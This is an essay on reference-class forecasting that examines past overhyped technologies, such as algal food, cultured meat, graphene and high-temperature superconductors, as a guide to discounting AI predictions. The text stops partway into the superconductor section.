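# Hyped materials and biotech breakthroughs as a reference class for AI predictions

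## How past cases are used to correct a forecast

Since the middle of the twentieth century, scientists, companies and journalists have predicted cheap food from algae, power from nuclear fusion, machines built molecule by molecule, electronics made of graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick) and cures that act on genes, usually within a few years or decades. Most of these technologies arrived late, arrived in a more limited form, or have not arrived. People now make predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) with similar confidence and similar timescales. Many listeners respond that experts were wrong when they said "soon" about graphene and fusion, so AI forecasts should be discounted in the same way.

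A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that their outcomes can help predict it. The base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. *Tech Hype is Cannibalizing the Future* (Hong, 2026) compares today's promise of an "Intelligence Age" within a few years to a similar promise that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky made in 1970. The user taw made a blunter argument of this kind in *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning. Taw put belief in a coming "singularity", a transformation of the world by superhuman AI, in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world. Taw wrote that this class has a success rate of 0%, and that the singularity should therefore get a very low probability.

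Behind the argument stands a method that psychologists devised for a humbler purpose, estimating how long projects take.

### The inside view and the outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the team had met every Friday for about a year, and had an outline and a couple of chapters, when he asked each member to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, to think of other teams at the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished, and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

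Fox's own estimate was within the optimistic range. He knew the history of the other teams but had never connected it with his forecast for this one. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the book. Kahneman calls the close match between the other teams' record and the outcome a fluke. He defends the method on more general grounds, arguing that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies and sometimes shows that the planners' own estimates are far off.

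The two-year estimates are inside-view forecasts, made from the details of the case, such as its plan, mechanism and progress so far. Fox's recollections supplied the outside view, a forecast made from the outcomes of similar cases. His answer contained two corrections, a 40% chance that the book would never appear and a delay of several years if it did. People who want to discount AI forecasts do not always say which correction they mean.

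Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) explains why the inside view produces underestimates. A building is finished on time only if materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each disruption is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large, and people intuitively underestimate it. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of going smoothly, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. Kahneman and Tversky called the resulting underestimation the "planning fallacy" and noted that it often persists even when planners are penalized for estimates that turn out too low. The same arithmetic applies to the longer chain of steps that takes a technology through a laboratory, a pilot plant, a regulator and a market.

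### From a best guess to a corrected forecast

Kahneman and Tversky did not tell forecasters to throw away what they know about the case. Their procedure has five steps. The forecaster picks a reference class, estimates the average and spread of its outcomes, makes an intuitive estimate for the new case, judges how well such estimates usually track results, and then moves the estimate toward the class average by a corresponding amount. In symbols, with *m* for the class average, *x* for the intuitive estimate and *r* for the correlation between estimates of this type and actual outcomes:

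corrected forecast = *m* + *r* × (*x* − *m*)

In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its kind average 4,000. The publisher can tell which of two manuscripts will sell more about 80% of the time. Doubling that share and subtracting one gives a rough value for *r* of 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. If the publisher's impressions had no connection with sales, *r* would be zero and the best guess for every book of this kind would be 4,000. With perfect foresight, *r* would be one and the forecast would stay at 12,000.

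The same correlation, *r*, determines how wide the forecaster's margin of error should be. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case equals the range for the class multiplied by √(1 − *r*²), so a correlation of 0.4 narrows the range by only 8%.

In the formula, the size of a discount depends on the typical outcome in the reference class and the accuracy of the people now making the forecasts. The record of graphene or fusion directly provides only the typical outcome, which leaves a gap in the argument about AI. If AI forecasters have predicted results more accurately than graphene's promoters did, their forecasts need a smaller correction, even with the same class average.

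AI forecasters might well object that a method that pulls every estimate toward the average will almost never predict something unprecedented. Kahneman and Tversky also considered this objection and accepted it, but they replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many ordinary ones as exceptional, which is usually not worth doing. There can be exceptions, since missing one very large event can do more harm than many false alarms.

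The 1977 procedure was a suggestion, which its inventors had not yet tested systematically. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg later turned the idea into a routine that a government could apply. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, reports that road projects cost on average 20.4% more to build than planners had forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and rail lines 44.7% more, with no improvement over 70 years. His remedy has three steps:

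1. Choose a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the new project in the distribution.

The reference class for British roads contained 172 completed projects. 40% had run over budget by at most 10%, and 80% by at most 32%. A planner willing to accept a one-in-five risk of overspending therefore adds 32%, which turns a £100 million estimate into £132 million. The first recorded use of this method was in October 2004, when the consultants Ove Arup reviewed a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had added 25% to a base cost of £255 million to allow for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Based on the reference class for rail, the project needed £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

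Flyvbjerg also writes that planners may ask for a smaller correction only if they have evidence that they estimate significantly better than their colleagues did on the projects in the class. Confidence in the plan does not count, because the earlier planners had that too. Flyvbjerg attributes some inaccurate forecasts to honest optimism and others to deliberate exaggeration by people competing for money. Past outcomes correct for both, but a promoter who exaggerates on purpose doesn't want to consult them.

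A reference class is easy to find for roads and tramways because hundreds have already been built. Flyvbjerg concedes that the choice is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and that the method can miss unprecedented outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky listed the date of an effective cure for leukemia among problems with little or no relevant record. Their partial solution was to compare a different quantity. Even if the costs of two development projects in different technologies may have nothing in common, the percentages by which they exceed their budgets can still be compared. For late technologies, the equivalent is the actual wait divided by the promised wait, a ratio that allows a fusion reactor to be compared with a graphene chip.

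### One forecast in three classes

After choosing a better quantity to forecast, a forecaster still has to choose a reference class. The publisher's book belongs among books by the same author, books on the same topic and hardcover novels in general, and each group has its own average. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and cite Hans Reichenbach's work on probability for it. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, explains that an event can be classified in various ways and that its probability can change with the classification. He argues that versions of the problem affect all the main theories of probability, not only the one that equates probability with frequency, as many philosophers had thought. These include the theory that treats probability as a person's degree of belief, so a forecaster who presents a probability as only an opinion still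 faces the problem.

A forecast that Elon Musk posted on 31 August 2026 shows how far the classes can diverge. Musk wrote that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, which was 16 months away.

In taw's class, beliefs in the coming of a new world, the base rate is zero and the forecast fails.

Dated public promises about AI form another reference class. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies and the bubbles they passed through, counted 239 promises with a definite target year. Companies and founders kept about 10% of them on time; for self-driving cars, they kept 6 out of 95. For the promises still unkept, the median wait was already 3.7 times as long as promised. At that multiple, Musk's forecast would still be unmet in the summer of 2031. The 10% excludes promises kept late, so it doesn't show how many were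 eventually kept.

By contrast, most recent forecasts of what AI systems can do, measured by tests and solved problems, predicted slower progress than occurred, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scored 18 months of them. This was true of both AI researchers and superforecasters, people selected for an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. Leaders of AI companies were the main exception, and they were only a little too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. Stretching Musk's timeline in the same proportion moves his date to between the end of 2027 and August 2030.

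The same forecast can therefore look hopeless, have a one-in-ten chance, or be roughly right with a delay of up to three years, depending on the reference class. All three figures are calculated correctly. Choosing a closer match doesn't settle the matter either. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a persistent critic of AI forecasts, compares Musk with his own record. Marcus recalls that in April 2024 Musk expected AI smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, and counts that as a miss. The match is very close, but a single case gives no distribution of outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky described this trade-off for books, where the widest class gives the best statistics and the poorest comparison.

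Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can make the problem much smaller for someone who predicts many cases at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. If they are right, it is easier to estimate how a few hundred AI forecasts will fare as a group than to estimate the probability that Musk's will come true.

For a single case, the choice of reference class has to rest on a reason to expect past outcomes to carry over. Readers of taw's post replied with rival classes, and one called the exchange "Reference Class Tennis". Another, writing as Roko, suggested that the method works because cases that share visible features also tend to share the hidden features that determine what happens. If Roko is right, expert excitement is a poor basis for a class unless it caused the delays. If the trouble with graphene was making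 large sheets cheaply, its record would be relevant to any AI forecast that depends on new manufacturing methods, but much less relevant to a forecast that a program will prove a theorem. To know whether a past case applies, a forecaster has to find the step at which the earlier forecast failed.

### Three milestones and five grades

Finding that step requires a clear account of what the forecaster promised. "Fusion power by 2000" may mean that a reactor will produce net energy once, that a utility will buy one, or that fusion will supply much of the world's electricity. These are three milestones:

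- **Demonstration**: the first time a technology does the thing promised, at any cost.
- **Competitive product**: a version that buyers choose over existing alternatives at its market price.
- **Wide use**: adoption on the scale that the original forecast promised.

Each milestone needs its own grade and its own resolution criterion, a rule set in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true.

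| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| On time | The milestone came by the forecast date, or earlier |
| Late | It came in full, after the forecast date |
| Reached in a smaller form | Something of the promised kind exists, but it does less, or serves far fewer uses or people, than the forecaster said |
| Not reached | The date has passed without even a smaller version |
| Not yet due | The date still lies ahead |

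If a forecaster gave a range of dates, it is fair to grade the forecast against the later end. A grade of "not reached" is provisional, because the technology can still arrive and the grade would then change to "late". Forecasts that are not yet due count as neither successes nor failures, and treating them as failures makes the base rate too low. Grading still requires judgment. Richard Albright used a panel of eight experts from a range of scientific fields to assess the 100 technology predictions in the futurist Herman Kahn's book *The Year 2000*, according to a review of the book by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

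A hypothetical case shows why the milestones need separate grades. In 2010 an engineer predicts asphalt that repairs its own cracks: a working test strip by 2013, a product on the market by 2016, and use on most new roads by 2020. The test strip works in 2012, but the material costs six times as much as ordinary asphalt. No buyer prefers it until 2019, when a few airports decide that closing a runway for repairs costs them even more. In 2020 it is used on those runways and almost no roads. The demonstration arrived on time, the competitive product was late, and use was much narrower than predicted. This forecast would count as a success in a base rate compiled from demonstrations but as a failure in one based on road use.

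## Algal food and cultured meat: costs projected from a small pilot

After the Second World War, scientists in the United States and Japan proposed feeding the world on chlorella, a single-celled green alga. Dried chlorella is about half protein, the nutrient that planners most feared would run short. Page (2019) writes in *The Future of Food Is Algae (Again)* that half the world's population was underfed at the time, and that forecasters expected the world's population to double to 5 billion by 2000. Scientists expected chlorella to yield fifty times as much protein per acre as other plants, according to the University of Houston's *Algae Burgers*, which summarizes a history by Warren Belasco.

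The Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organization, led the American effort. Its president, Vannevar Bush, had helped oversee the development of the atomic bomb. *Early US-Japan collaborations in algal biofuels research* (Coaldrake, 2021) cites a 1952 letter in which Bush argued that better food supplies could be decisive for friendly relations between countries. The US Office of Naval Research paid for the Japanese biologist Hiroshi Tamiya to visit American laboratories, and the Rockefeller Foundation later gave $25,000 for his research.

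In October 1953, Milner wrote in *Scientific American* that chlorella might become an important part of the world's food supply (*Algae as Food*). The next June, *Looking Back* (1954), in the Church of Scotland's magazine *Life and Work*, put the yield at 40 tons of dry food per acre per year, about 20 times that of a conventional crop, and reported a prediction of more than 110 tons. At the higher rate, a million acres would supply half of humanity's protein.

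### Efficiency in dim light

The 110 tons almost certainly comes from a laboratory experiment. Burlew (1953), in *Algal Culture*, the Carnegie Institution's book on the subject, reports that chlorella had converted 23.5% of the visible light it received into plant matter. At that efficiency, average sunlight in San Jose, California, would produce 70 grams of dry algae per square meter per day, or 114 tons per acre per year. Krauss (1962), in *Mass Culture of Algae for Food and Other Organic Compounds*, later wrote that people had been impressed by the contrast between an efficiency of nearly 25% for algae and under 1% for crops.

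However, the 25% figure was for algae grown in a dim laboratory, while the 1% figure was for crops in a field. Burlew's book says that algae and crop plants perform about equally well under the same conditions, both converting up to about 20% of visible light when it is very weak and 2 to 3% in full sun.

The efficiency falls because a cell can process only so much light at once. Bush worked out what this means for a deep, dense culture. If *I* is the brightness of the sunlight and *S* is the brightness at which a cell is saturated, the share of the light that the culture can use is:

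share used = (*S* / *I*) × (ln(*I* / *S*) + 1)

Summer sunlight measures about 8,000 foot-candles, but photosynthesis in chlorella saturates at about 400. These values imply that the culture uses only 20% of the light and loses the rest as heat. Researchers hoped to reduce this loss by stirring the culture hard enough that each cell spent only a moment at a time at the bright surface. Strong turbulence raised the yield by 67% in one small laboratory chamber, but nobody had shown that this would work outdoors.

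Some scientists saw the problem early. Brown, Bonner and Weir (1957), three professors at the California Institute of Technology, pointed out that crops and algae yield the same amount of plant material per unit of area when given the same amount of carbon dioxide. Preparing land for algae cost 10 to 100 times as much as preparing it for ordinary farming, and they called the product "a nasty little green vegetable". They expected conventional agriculture to expand first.

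### From a rooftop to an acre

The main American test was a pilot plant that the consulting firm Arthur D. Little ran for the Carnegie Institution on a roof in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the second half of 1951. An earlier design with glass-covered steel tanks would have cost $1.30 per square foot, or about $57,000 per acre. The firm tried a cheaper container, a flat tube of thin polyethylene with a growing area of about 600 square feet. The tube leaked at the seams and trapped heat. Spraying it with water failed to cool it, so the engineers had to install a heat exchanger. Tiny animals called rotifers infested a later unit and ate the algae. Burlew puts the total harvest at nearly 100 pounds of dry chlorella, while Krauss puts it at about 180.

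The first tube averaged about 6 grams per square meter per day, and 11 over its best ten days. The engineers based their projection on five December days when the later unit had produced 4 grams. Adjusting for the longer days and stronger sun of the American Southwest gave 25 grams, and they settled on 20 as a safe figure. They conceded that half that figure was closer to what they had measured.

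Burlew wrote that there was not yet a sound basis for estimating what algae would eventually cost. Krauss reports that the firm nevertheless estimated $0.17 to $0.25 per pound.

Work continued in Japan after the American pilot closed. Government and industry committed $3 million to a Microalgae Research Institute in a suburb of Tokyo, with an acre of ponds. Krauss gives its average output in 1960 as 208 kilograms per acre per month, though his monthly figures add up to 2,685 kilograms for the year, slightly more than that average implies. If half of that total was protein, the acre produced nearly 3,000 pounds of protein.

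Page reports that, based on the American pilot, people were promised 17,000 to 40,000 pounds of protein per acre. The Tokyo plant achieved between 7% and 17% of that, which was still more than six times as much protein per acre as soybeans.

The table puts these yields on one scale, assuming that algae are half protein and that each daily rate lasts all year. Tons are US tons of 2,000 pounds.

| Yield | Grams per m² per day | Tons per acre per year | Pounds of protein per acre per year |
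|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory efficiency applied to sunlight (Burlew) | 70 | 114 | 114,000 |
| Projection from the 1951 pilot (Burlew) | 20 | 33 | 33,000 |
| Average of the first pilot tube (Burlew) | 6 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Tamiya's experimental cultures, 1956 (Coaldrake) | 12.1 | 20 | 20,000 |
| Tokyo production ponds, 1960 (Krauss) | 1.8 | 3 | 3,000 |
| Soybeans (Brown and colleagues) | – | – | 450 |

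Burlew's book converts the 20 grams to only 17.5 tons per acre, apparently because of an arithmetic error. That figure is probably the source of the 17,000 pounds at the low end of the promised range.

Krauss nevertheless concluded that algal protein was too expensive "in spite of yields which approach the early predictions". By his own figures, this is wrong if he meant the production ponds, which yielded only 4 grams per square meter per day in their best month, August 1959. The remark fits Tamiya's experimental cultures in Tokyo, which averaged 12.1 grams a day over a year. That rate is equivalent to more than the 17.5 tons printed in the Carnegie book, and is 60% of the 20 grams a day on which that figure was based. Krauss cites the 1957 article in which Tamiya published the result, so he may well have had it in mind, although he does not say so.

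On this reading, the early yield forecast was fairly good for a carefully tended experiment but very poor for an acre of ponds in the same city, which grew algae at about a seventh of the rate. Part of the reason, according to Krauss, is that the ponds lost most of the carbon dioxide the institute pumped into them and were stirred too slowly. Part of the site was also still used for experiments, so a purely commercial plant might have done better.

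### Why low yields meant high prices

The shortfall in yield mattered because every acre needed tanks, pumps, gas and centrifuges. Burlew explains that the total cost of growing algae is roughly proportional to the area, so the cost per pound doubles when the yield halves. There would still have been enough land, since at the Tokyo yield, half the protein for 2.5 billion people would have required about 22 million acres, roughly the area of Indiana.

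The Tokyo institute sold its chlorella for roughly $2 per pound, eight to twelve times the American estimate. Even at that price, sales covered the running costs only in the months of high production. The yield was about a sixth of the pilot's projection using the printed figure of 17.5 tons, or about an eleventh using the corrected figure of 33. If the cost estimate assumed the projected yield, the shortfall could explain much of the difference in price.

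The forecast failed at scale-up, the move from pilot quantities to industrial production. The engineers had shown that chlorella could grow outdoors, but they estimated its price from a yield that no facility had sustained. An AI forecast has the same weakness if it assumes that the cost or error rate of a small trial will hold across an industry. A forecast of a model's test score does not depend on scale-up.

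### Who would eat it

Chlorella also had to compete as food. Animal tests were encouraging. In one, rats fed bread and lysine (an amino acid) gained more weight when their diet included 4% chlorella. In a US Army trial that Krauss describes, however, five young men tolerated up to 100 grams a day but had digestive trouble above that. They ate increasing amounts for 40 days, baked into gingerbread and chocolate cake or mixed with milk. At 500 grams, the dry weight of one man's daily stool was more than four times normal.

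Processing made the algae's protein easier to digest. In Japan, five students ate 30 grams a day of chlorella that had been treated with methanol, and digested about 86% of its protein, the same as for soybeans. When the algae had only been blanched, the figure was 75%. These trials were tiny, but they suggest that an extra step in the factory could solve the digestibility problem.

Taste was another obstacle. *Algae Burgers* reports that people who tried the food spoke of a "Gag Factor", and that promoters began recommending chlorella as an additive to other foods.

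Meanwhile, synthetic fertilizer and high-yielding cereals made conventional American farming more productive than the pessimists of the 1940s had anticipated. Algae also had to compete with the meal left over after pressing oil from soybeans, cottonseed, peanuts and sunflower seeds, as the nutritionist Scrimshaw (1965) pointed out in *Eat Your Veggies*. This meal is about 50% protein, much like chlorella, and sales of the oil cover much of the cost of producing it. A forecaster therefore needed to predict the price of soybeans as well as the price of algae.

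Chlorella survived in uses other than cheap protein. By 1962 nearly all of the Tokyo institute's output went into making Yakult, a fermented milk drink that sold 3 million bottles a day in Japan. Yakult's makers used dried chlorella because it sped up the fermentation. Space agencies studied algae as a way to recycle air and waste on long flights. Health-food shops sold chlorella as a supplement, and by the early 2010s Asian producers were growing about 5,000 tonnes a year.

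By the milestones used here, the demonstration came in 1951 and a competitive product followed in a smaller form, but wide use has not followed in the seven decades since. Claims made in the 1950s rarely included a deadline, so it is impossible to calculate how many times longer than promised this has taken.

The projections continued after the food campaign had faded. *Large-scale production of algae*, a technical report on a later pilot in Richmond, California, estimated that algae from future large plants would cost 3 to 10 cents per pound and concluded that algae should be able to compete with conventional agriculture. For fuel, *Economics of production of microalgae in high intensity mass culture* estimated that algae could yield oil for as little as $1.58 per gallon. Mongabay's *An in-depth look at biofuels from algae* (2007) surveyed company claims of cheap algal fuel, most of which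 involved closed growing vessels, and found that no project had demonstrated the technology on a large scale after decades of development.

### Cultured meat and its launch dates

Cultured meat is animal tissue grown from cells in a bioreactor, a vessel that keeps the cells fed and free of contamination. Its promoters, unlike chlorella's, often gave dates for their predictions. Journalists at *Mother Jones* collected 186 public predictions, mostly by companies in the industry, and Dullaghan added 87 more in *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*. According to Dullaghan's update, the dates for 90 of the 273 predictions had passed by January 2022. Ten were right, and the other 80 all overestimated how much cultured meat would be on sale.

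That is a success rate of 11%, close to the 10% of dated AI promises that companies and founders kept on time, according to Huxiu. The cultured meat figure covers only the predictions with the earliest dates. Someone who promises a product for next year may be more optimistic than someone who promises it for 2035, so a higher share of the other 183 predictions could come true.

A commenter on *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* expected most companies' forecasts to be too optimistic, since a young industry needs excitement to attract money and staff. Flyvbjerg found the same deliberate exaggeration among promoters of rail lines and roads. Such exaggeration makes a founder's launch date weak evidence even if the technology is sound.

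Cultured meat launched late, and equipment costs are one likely reason. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Sustainable meat?* (2022), a writer who had been optimistic in 2016 describes becoming more cautious. The writer notes that bioreactors are expensive to build and run, and that the hopeful projections depend on a dramatic fall in costs. The projections for chlorella similarly depended on yields that had not yet been achieved.

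For its 2022 report *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050*, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked a panel of paid forecasters how likely annual cultured meat sales were to pass thresholds between 100,000 and 50 million tonnes by 2031, 2036 and 2051. The highest threshold is about a seventh of the 346 million tonnes of conventional meat the world produced in 2018. The panel expected limited production.

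Two reviewers have since argued that the panel was too pessimistic. According to *Rethinking the future of cultured meat*, which summarizes their evaluations, they criticized the study's small sample, a mistake with units and the use of geometric means. A geometric mean gives low answers more weight than an ordinary average does. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 25%, the ordinary average is 13% but the geometric mean is 5%. The reviewers also objected that the study treated engineers' cost analyses as predictions. Such an analysis estimates what meat would cost under stated assumptions about equipment and ingredients, so the estimate can be too high or too low if those assumptions change.

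In *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, one of the reviewers, Manheim (2025), wrote in September 2025 that input costs were falling and luxury markets were emerging, but that mass production by 2050 was uncertain. A luxury market would give cultured meat a competitive product on a smaller scale, as Yakult did for chlorella. To grow beyond that, cultured meat would need costs that keep falling as production increases, as they did for solar cells. This never happened with chlorella, whose wholesale price in the early 2010s, $20 to $30 per kilogram, was not far from the Tokyo institute's $4 in 1961 after adjusting for inflation.

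## Graphene and high-temperature superconductors: from a record property to a usable material

The forecasts for graphene came from flakes that researchers needed a microscope to find, much as the yield forecasts for chlorella came from a rooftop pilot of about 600 square feet.

Graphene is a single layer of carbon atoms in a honeycomb pattern. Graphite, the material in pencils, is made of many such layers. In 2004 the physicists Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov, at the University of Manchester, isolated a single layer by pulling graphite apart with sticky tape. They won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2010.

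### What one flake could do

The peeled graphene flakes were almost perfect crystals. *Large-Area High-Throughput Identification and Quality Control of Graphene and Few-Layer Graphene* (Balandin, 2010) credits these flakes with the discovery of graphene's extraordinary electronic, thermal, optical and mechanical properties. One layer absorbs only about 2.3% of visible light, which suggested that graphene could be used in screens. Electrons also move through it many times more easily than through silicon, so it seemed promising for faster transistors, the switches in computer chips.

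In 2008, researchers at Columbia University measured the strength of graphene by laying the material over holes about a micrometer (a thousandth of a millimeter) wide and pushing a diamond tip into each patch until it broke. The familiar statement that graphene is 200 times stronger than steel comes from that experiment.

The measurement was sound, but a large sheet would not be as strong. If each square micrometer had a one-in-a-million chance of a serious flaw, a patch like those at Columbia would almost always have none. A square millimeter, which is a million times larger than a square micrometer, would have a 63% chance of at least one, and a square centimeter would have about 100. A stretched sheet tears at its weakest point, so a larger sheet is weaker although the material is the same.

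The problem with powder is that current has to cross from flake to flake, and a force on a plastic part has to pass through the plastic to reach the flakes. *High yield production of graphene by liquid phase exfoliation of graphite* (2008) reported a conductivity of 476 siemens per meter for a film of flakes and 45 for a mixture of flakes and plastic. Copper's is about 60 million. But the mixture conducted about as well as the best plastics filled with carbon nanotubes (rolled-up sheets of the same carbon), so the powder had a plausible future as an additive, though not as a substitute for copper.

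### What each production route loses

Peeling makes the best crystals, one at a time. It suits a physics laboratory and has no prospect of supplying a factory.

Liquid exfoliation makes graphene in bulk, but with little control over thickness. The review *Production, Processing and Placement of Graphene and Two Dimensional Crystals* (2012) describes mixing graphite into a liquid, separating the layers with ultrasound, and centrifuging the liquid to remove pieces that failed to split. In *Liquid phase production of graphene by exfoliation of graphite in surfactant/water solutions* (2008), Hernandez, Lotya and colleagues found that more than 40% of the flakes they examined had fewer than five layers, but only about 3% were single layers. The review also warns that yield by weight includes all the graphitic material in the liquid, however thick. A producer could therefore report a high yield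 even if most of the material was thin graphite.

A chemical version of the process uses strong oxidizing acids to force oxygen between the layers, which then separate easily in water. Removing the oxygen leaves holes and residues that obstruct electrons.

In 2008, the early liquids held at most 0.01 milligrams of graphene per milliliter, so a kilogram of flakes required 100,000 liters. Producers have since solved the problem of quantity. NanoXplore, a company in Montreal, can make 4,000 tonnes of graphene powder a year, according to Graphene-Info's *NanoXplore*.

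Chemical vapor deposition makes continuous graphene film by passing a carbon-bearing gas such as methane over hot copper foil, where carbon atoms form a layer on the metal. In 2010 researchers in South Korea made a film 30 inches across the diagonal and built a touch screen with graphene electrodes. But growth starts at many points, and the patches meet at misaligned boundaries. Manufacturers then have to move the one-atom-thick film from the copper to another surface without wrinkling, tearing or contaminating it. Inspection was also difficult. Balandin noted that chipmakers needed large, high-quality wafers, while the usual methods of checking graphene covered regions only a few micrometers wide.

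### What 60 producers were selling

In 2018 Kauling and colleagues, a team led from the National University of Singapore, published tests of material that more than 60 suppliers in the Americas, Asia and Europe were selling as graphene. They counted flakes up to ten layers thick as graphene, because thicker ones lose its useful properties. According to the university's announcement, *Researchers offer solution in fight against fake graphene* (2018), most samples contained less than 10% graphene, and only one contained more than 40% high-quality graphene. The rest of the material was largely graphite powder.

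Gizmodo's *Most Commercial Graphene Is Just Expensive Pencil Lead, New Study Finds* reports that no company's powder was more than 50% graphene and that a third of the companies were below 10%, which differs slightly from the paper's own numbers. The two accounts disagree on how many suppliers were in the worst group, but in both, hardly any supplier sold powder that was even half graphene.

The result also weakens some of the evidence against graphene, because a manufacturer that bought powder sold as graphene and gave up when its product didn't improve may have tested graphite instead.

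The study has limitations. It covered only material made by liquid exfoliation. The physicist Peter Bøggild, who was not involved, pointed out that the paper does not explain how the companies were chosen, so it may have missed a good producer. Chemistry World's *An independent view on the graphene war* accepts that some suppliers pass off graphite as graphene but rejects the idea that all low-grade material is misleading. A concrete maker may be able to use flakes that a chipmaker could not, as long as every batch is the same.

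### Forecasts against sales in 2025 and 2026

The European Union made the largest public investment in graphene. Its ten-year, €1 billion Graphene Flagship aimed to bring the material from the laboratory to the market in faster and more reliable electronic and optical devices, longer-lasting batteries and greener construction materials, according to Chemistry World's *A decade on how has the EU's €1 billion gamble*. The ten years ended in 2023.

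Graphene transistors leak current when they should be off because graphene lacks the band gap, a range of energies that electrons cannot have, that lets silicon transistors switch off. Physicists had known this from theory since the 1940s. Some hoped to create a gap by cutting graphene into very narrow ribbons, but rough edges slowed the electrons and removed much of graphene's advantage. IDTechEx's *Graphene & 2D Materials 2026-2036*, a market study by a British research firm, names the missing band gap and strong competition from existing materials as what held back graphene transistors and transparent films for screens. IDTechEx's *Graphene Market* reports that graphene films are starting to sell in sensors and optoelectronics (devices that convert between light and electricity).

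Graphene has done somewhat better in batteries. Novoselov says in Times Higher Education's *Konstantin Novoselov* that anyone with a Chinese mobile phone probably uses graphene every day, because manufacturers put it into the battery technology. A larger role is still ahead. The Chicago start-up Volexion coats battery materials with graphene and reports up to twice the battery life in its own tests. According to Daftari (2026), in *Graphene's commercial moment could be here*, the company was still going through customers' approval process as of November 2026 and planned a pilot production line for 2027.

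In March 2025, the British company Concretene used a graphene additive to make 60 railway sleepers, each with 3.75 kilograms less cement than the standard design. Daftari also lists golf-cart parts, in production since October 2025, and the soles of sports shoes. These are real products, but they fall far short of transforming the electronics industry.

Forecasts of market size appear to have been more accurate, though estimates of the actual market vary widely. An undated Graphene Flagship brochure forecast a market of €150–550 million by 2025. IMARC Group's *Graphene Market Size, Share, Trends and Forecast* estimates the 2025 market at $400 million, while *Graphene Market by Product Type* estimates it at $1.39 billion. Estimates for 2026 are closer but still far apart, at $970 million in Wissen Research's *Graphene Market Set to Reach US$ 3.94 Billion by 2031* (2026) and $1.64 billion in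 Fact.MR's *Graphene Market to Reach USD 7.95 Billion by 2036* (2026).

Ten years earlier, IDTechEx's *Graphene, 2D Materials and Carbon Nanotubes* had forecast only $220 million for 2026, from sales of nearly 3,800 tonnes. IDTechEx counted only the graphene itself, not the value of products containing it. If the other firms counted more than that, the forecast may have been accurate or even too high. MarketsandMarkets' *Graphene Market* forecast $1.479 billion for 2025, which was either 6% or 270% above the outcome, depending on which estimate for that year is right.

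| Forecast | Position in 2025–2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Better electronic and optical devices by 2023 | Some sensors and optoelectronics | Reached in a smaller form |
| Longer-lasting batteries by 2023 | Probably in some Chinese phones; a cathode coating in customer testing | Reached in a smaller form |
| Greener construction materials by 2023 | Small production runs, such as 60 sleepers | Reached in a smaller form |
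| €150–550 million market by 2025 (Graphene Flagship) | $400 million to $1.39 billion | On time |
| $1.479 billion market in 2025 (MarketsandMarkets) | $400 million to $1.39 billion | Reached in a smaller form |
| $220 million market in 2026 (IDTechEx) | $970 million to $1.64 billion, perhaps on a wider definition | Probably on time |
| Demand of 9,000–170,000 tonnes in 2028 (Graphene Flagship) | – | Not yet due |

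NanoXplore shows how much the size of the graphene market depends on its definition. The company's revenue in the year to June 2025 was C$128.9 million (about US$94 million), nearly a quarter of IMARC's estimate for the world market. But much of what it sells is plastic and composite parts, in which graphene may be a small ingredient. It lost C$9.7 million that year and C$2.6 million in the first three months of 2026 (NanoXplore, 2026). According to IDTechEx, only a handful of graphene companies have made sustained profits.

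The Flagship's leaders point to other results. Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* (2023) lists 83 patents, just over 100 products, and 17 spin-off companies with about €130 million in private funding. According to Engineers Ireland, the project also produced 3.5 patent applications per €10 million of funding, beating an official target of one. But patents are a poor proxy for sales, and a product count treats a shoe sole the same as a computer chip.

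The economic claims need more care. The Graphene Flagship cites a study it commissioned from the WifOR Institute, which estimated €5.8 billion in added value, or 14.5 times the European Commission's direct investment. But relative to the €1.4 billion total investment in the projects, the multiple is about four. The Flagship's page also puts 81,622 jobs "in Europe", while Nanowerk's *From lab to market* gives 81,000 as the international figure for 2030 and just over 38,000 for Europe. These numbers are partly forecasts.

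### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance below a certain temperature. Until 1986 the highest such temperature was about 23 kelvin, or −250 °C, which required cooling with expensive liquid helium. That year Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found a ceramic that began to superconduct at around 35 kelvin. Early in 1987 groups in Houston and Alabama reported that a related compound, yttrium barium copper oxide, worked at 93 kelvin. It could therefore be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is cheap and boils at 77 kelvin.

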